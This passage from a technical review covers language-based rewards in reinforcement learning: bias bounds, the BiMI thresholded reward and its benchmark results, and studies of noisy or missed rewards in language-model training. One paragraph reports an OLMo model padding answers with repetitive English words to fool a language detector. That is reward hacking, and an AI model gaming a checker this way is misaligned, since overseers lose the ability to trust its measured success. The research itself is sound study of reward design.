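They then apply a result by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan from 2021 about agents that rely on such guesses. It gives an upper limit for the part of the agent's loss that comes from the guess, called the bias:

bias ≤ (1 − β)γ(B₁ + B₂).

Here β is between 0 and 1, and a lower β means the agent relies more on the guess. B₁ adds up, along the best policy's path, how far h falls below the true values. B₂ adds up, along the path of the agent's own policy, how far h exceeds the best return under the modified reward. Both sums give less weight to later steps.

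A guess h is *pessimistic* if, in every state s, the best action's reward plus the discounted guess for the next state is at least h(s). B₂ then can't be positive, so B₁ alone limits the bias. If h is too high in some states, this guarantee no longer holds. The agent may seek out those states because they seem valuable, which makes B₂ larger and leads to still more visits.

This makes it plausible that false rewards are worse, but it doesn't prove it, because a higher upper limit doesn't necessarily mean slower learning. The formula also penalizes missed rewards, since B₁ grows when h is too low. The argument assumes that an instruction is complete once the agent reaches certain states, which suits "get the key" better than an instruction about how to move.

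The argument about false rewards also doesn't fit the exact definition of h in the paper's appendix, which multiplies the true value by a factor between 0 and 1. Under that definition, h could never be too high. The argument depends on the looser description of h as an estimate based on the apparent distance to the goal. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory.

### BiMI: fewer and stricter rewards

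The remedy that Huang, Liu and colleagues propose is BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), which gives fewer rewards and requires a closer match. For instruction l and trajectory τ, the reward is

F = max(1[p(l|τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0).

The score p(l|τ) measures how well the trajectory matches the instruction. The term in square brackets is 1 if this score reaches the threshold q, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets the reward only once, and the system then moves on to the next instruction, so the agent can no longer keep collecting small rewards by staying close to a match.

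The researchers set q using examples of correct matches, with the aim of accepting at least 90% of them. (Their pseudocode takes the 90th percentile of the scores, which would accept only about 10%. But the models recognised about 95% to 98% of correct matches in testing, so the experiments probably used a lower threshold.)

The other term, p(l), is the fraction of time steps in the previous round of training on which the score for this instruction passed the threshold. If the model detects "climb the ladder" on 2% of steps, the reward for it is 0.98, but the reward falls to 0.30 if the model detects it on 70% of steps regardless of what the agent is doing.

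The results for PixL2R show what each part contributed:

| Added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| PixL2R with the threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| PixL2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, BiMI tripled PixL2R's score, from half of plain PPO's score to well above it. The reported average improvement over the three environments is 67%, but nearly all of this comes from Minigrid. The score rose by 14% in Montezuma's Revenge and fell by 15% in Crafter. ELLM- showed the same pattern, with gains of 74% in Minigrid and 4% in Montezuma's Revenge and a loss of 12% in Crafter.

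In Crafter, the threshold helped slightly, but the frequency term hurt performance. BiMI reduces the reward for anything that happens often, whether the detector is frequently wrong or the agent is correctly repeating an action it needs to stay alive, such as drinking water.

Combining BiMI with DEIR gave the most promising result. In Montezuma's Revenge the combination scored 0.267, about 50% more than DEIR alone, and ELLM- with BiMI and DEIR scored 0.279. BiMI removed most of the rewards for falling off cliffs. Its own rewards were too rare to guide the agent by themselves, but DEIR rewarded the agent for exploring between them. In Minigrid the combination was only slightly better than DEIR alone, and in Crafter it was much worse. The case that language adds something to a good novelty bonus therefore depends on one of the three games.

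As with earlier lists of commands, a single false match moves the system on too early, though a strict threshold makes false matches less likely.

*VLAW* (2026) uses a similar threshold to judge whether a robot has succeeded. A vision-language model that gave plain yes-or-no answers classed too many failed attempts as successes, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives in a sample of 40 attempts labelled by people.

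### Errors that do little harm

Systematic errors in a reward mislead the agent more than random ones. LEARN tolerated random noise, which tends to cancel out over many steps. Suppose each step has an error of 0.1 that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The total error over 100 steps is zero on average and usually between about -1 and 1. If a model instead adds 0.1 every time the agent stands at the edge of a cliff, 100 steps there earn an extra 10, which teaches the agent to go to the cliff.

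Methods designed for random errors may therefore not help. Müller and Kudenko tried a training method meant to be more robust to wrong labels, and it made no difference. They suggest this may be because their model's mistakes followed from its preference for the second image and so were not random. Using a potential gave better protection against such mistakes.

Some errors can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied reinforcement learning for language models, where the model receives a reward for a complete answer. They analysed policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In their simplest case, training changes the score that determines an answer's probability at a rate of

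π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward. A common answer can therefore gain ground faster than a better but rarer one.

Suppose the best answer has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0.8, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The rate is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as high. The model soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, so it hardly ever tries the best one. If the mediocre answer wrongly gets a reward of −1, its rate is slightly negative, and training moves towards the best answer instead.

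Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a simplified model, a single prompt and exact knowledge of the average reward. They also ran tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using prompts with two requirements. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one. The model could learn both when it was rewarded only for meeting them together.

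The error that helps here is failing to reward partial success, so the result supports a strict reward like BiMI more than it contradicts it. The agent that kept walking to the locked door had a similar problem, because an easy part of the task distracted it from the whole task. The same analysis identifies false rewards that do little harm, such as rewards for behaviour the agent almost never tries. A false reward for falling off a cliff isn't one of these, because an agent falls often early in training.

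However, rewarding only complete success works only if the agent sometimes succeeds, and a random agent in Montezuma's Revenge almost never does. Even in the language-model experiments, the model sometimes learned both requirements from partial rewards but not from the all-or-nothing reward.

Missed rewards can also slow learning. *TinyV* (2025) proves, under some assumptions about the training algorithm, that they reduce how much a language model improves at each step. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case by rejecting every answer written in English, even correct ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at the task, so the missed rewards only delayed them.

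They could recover because some correct answers still earned a reward. If the checking program rejects every answer on a subject, the model can't learn anything from practising it. Similarly, if an agent's detector never recognises "climb down the ladder", the agent can't learn from that instruction and has to find the ladder through the task reward or a novelty bonus.
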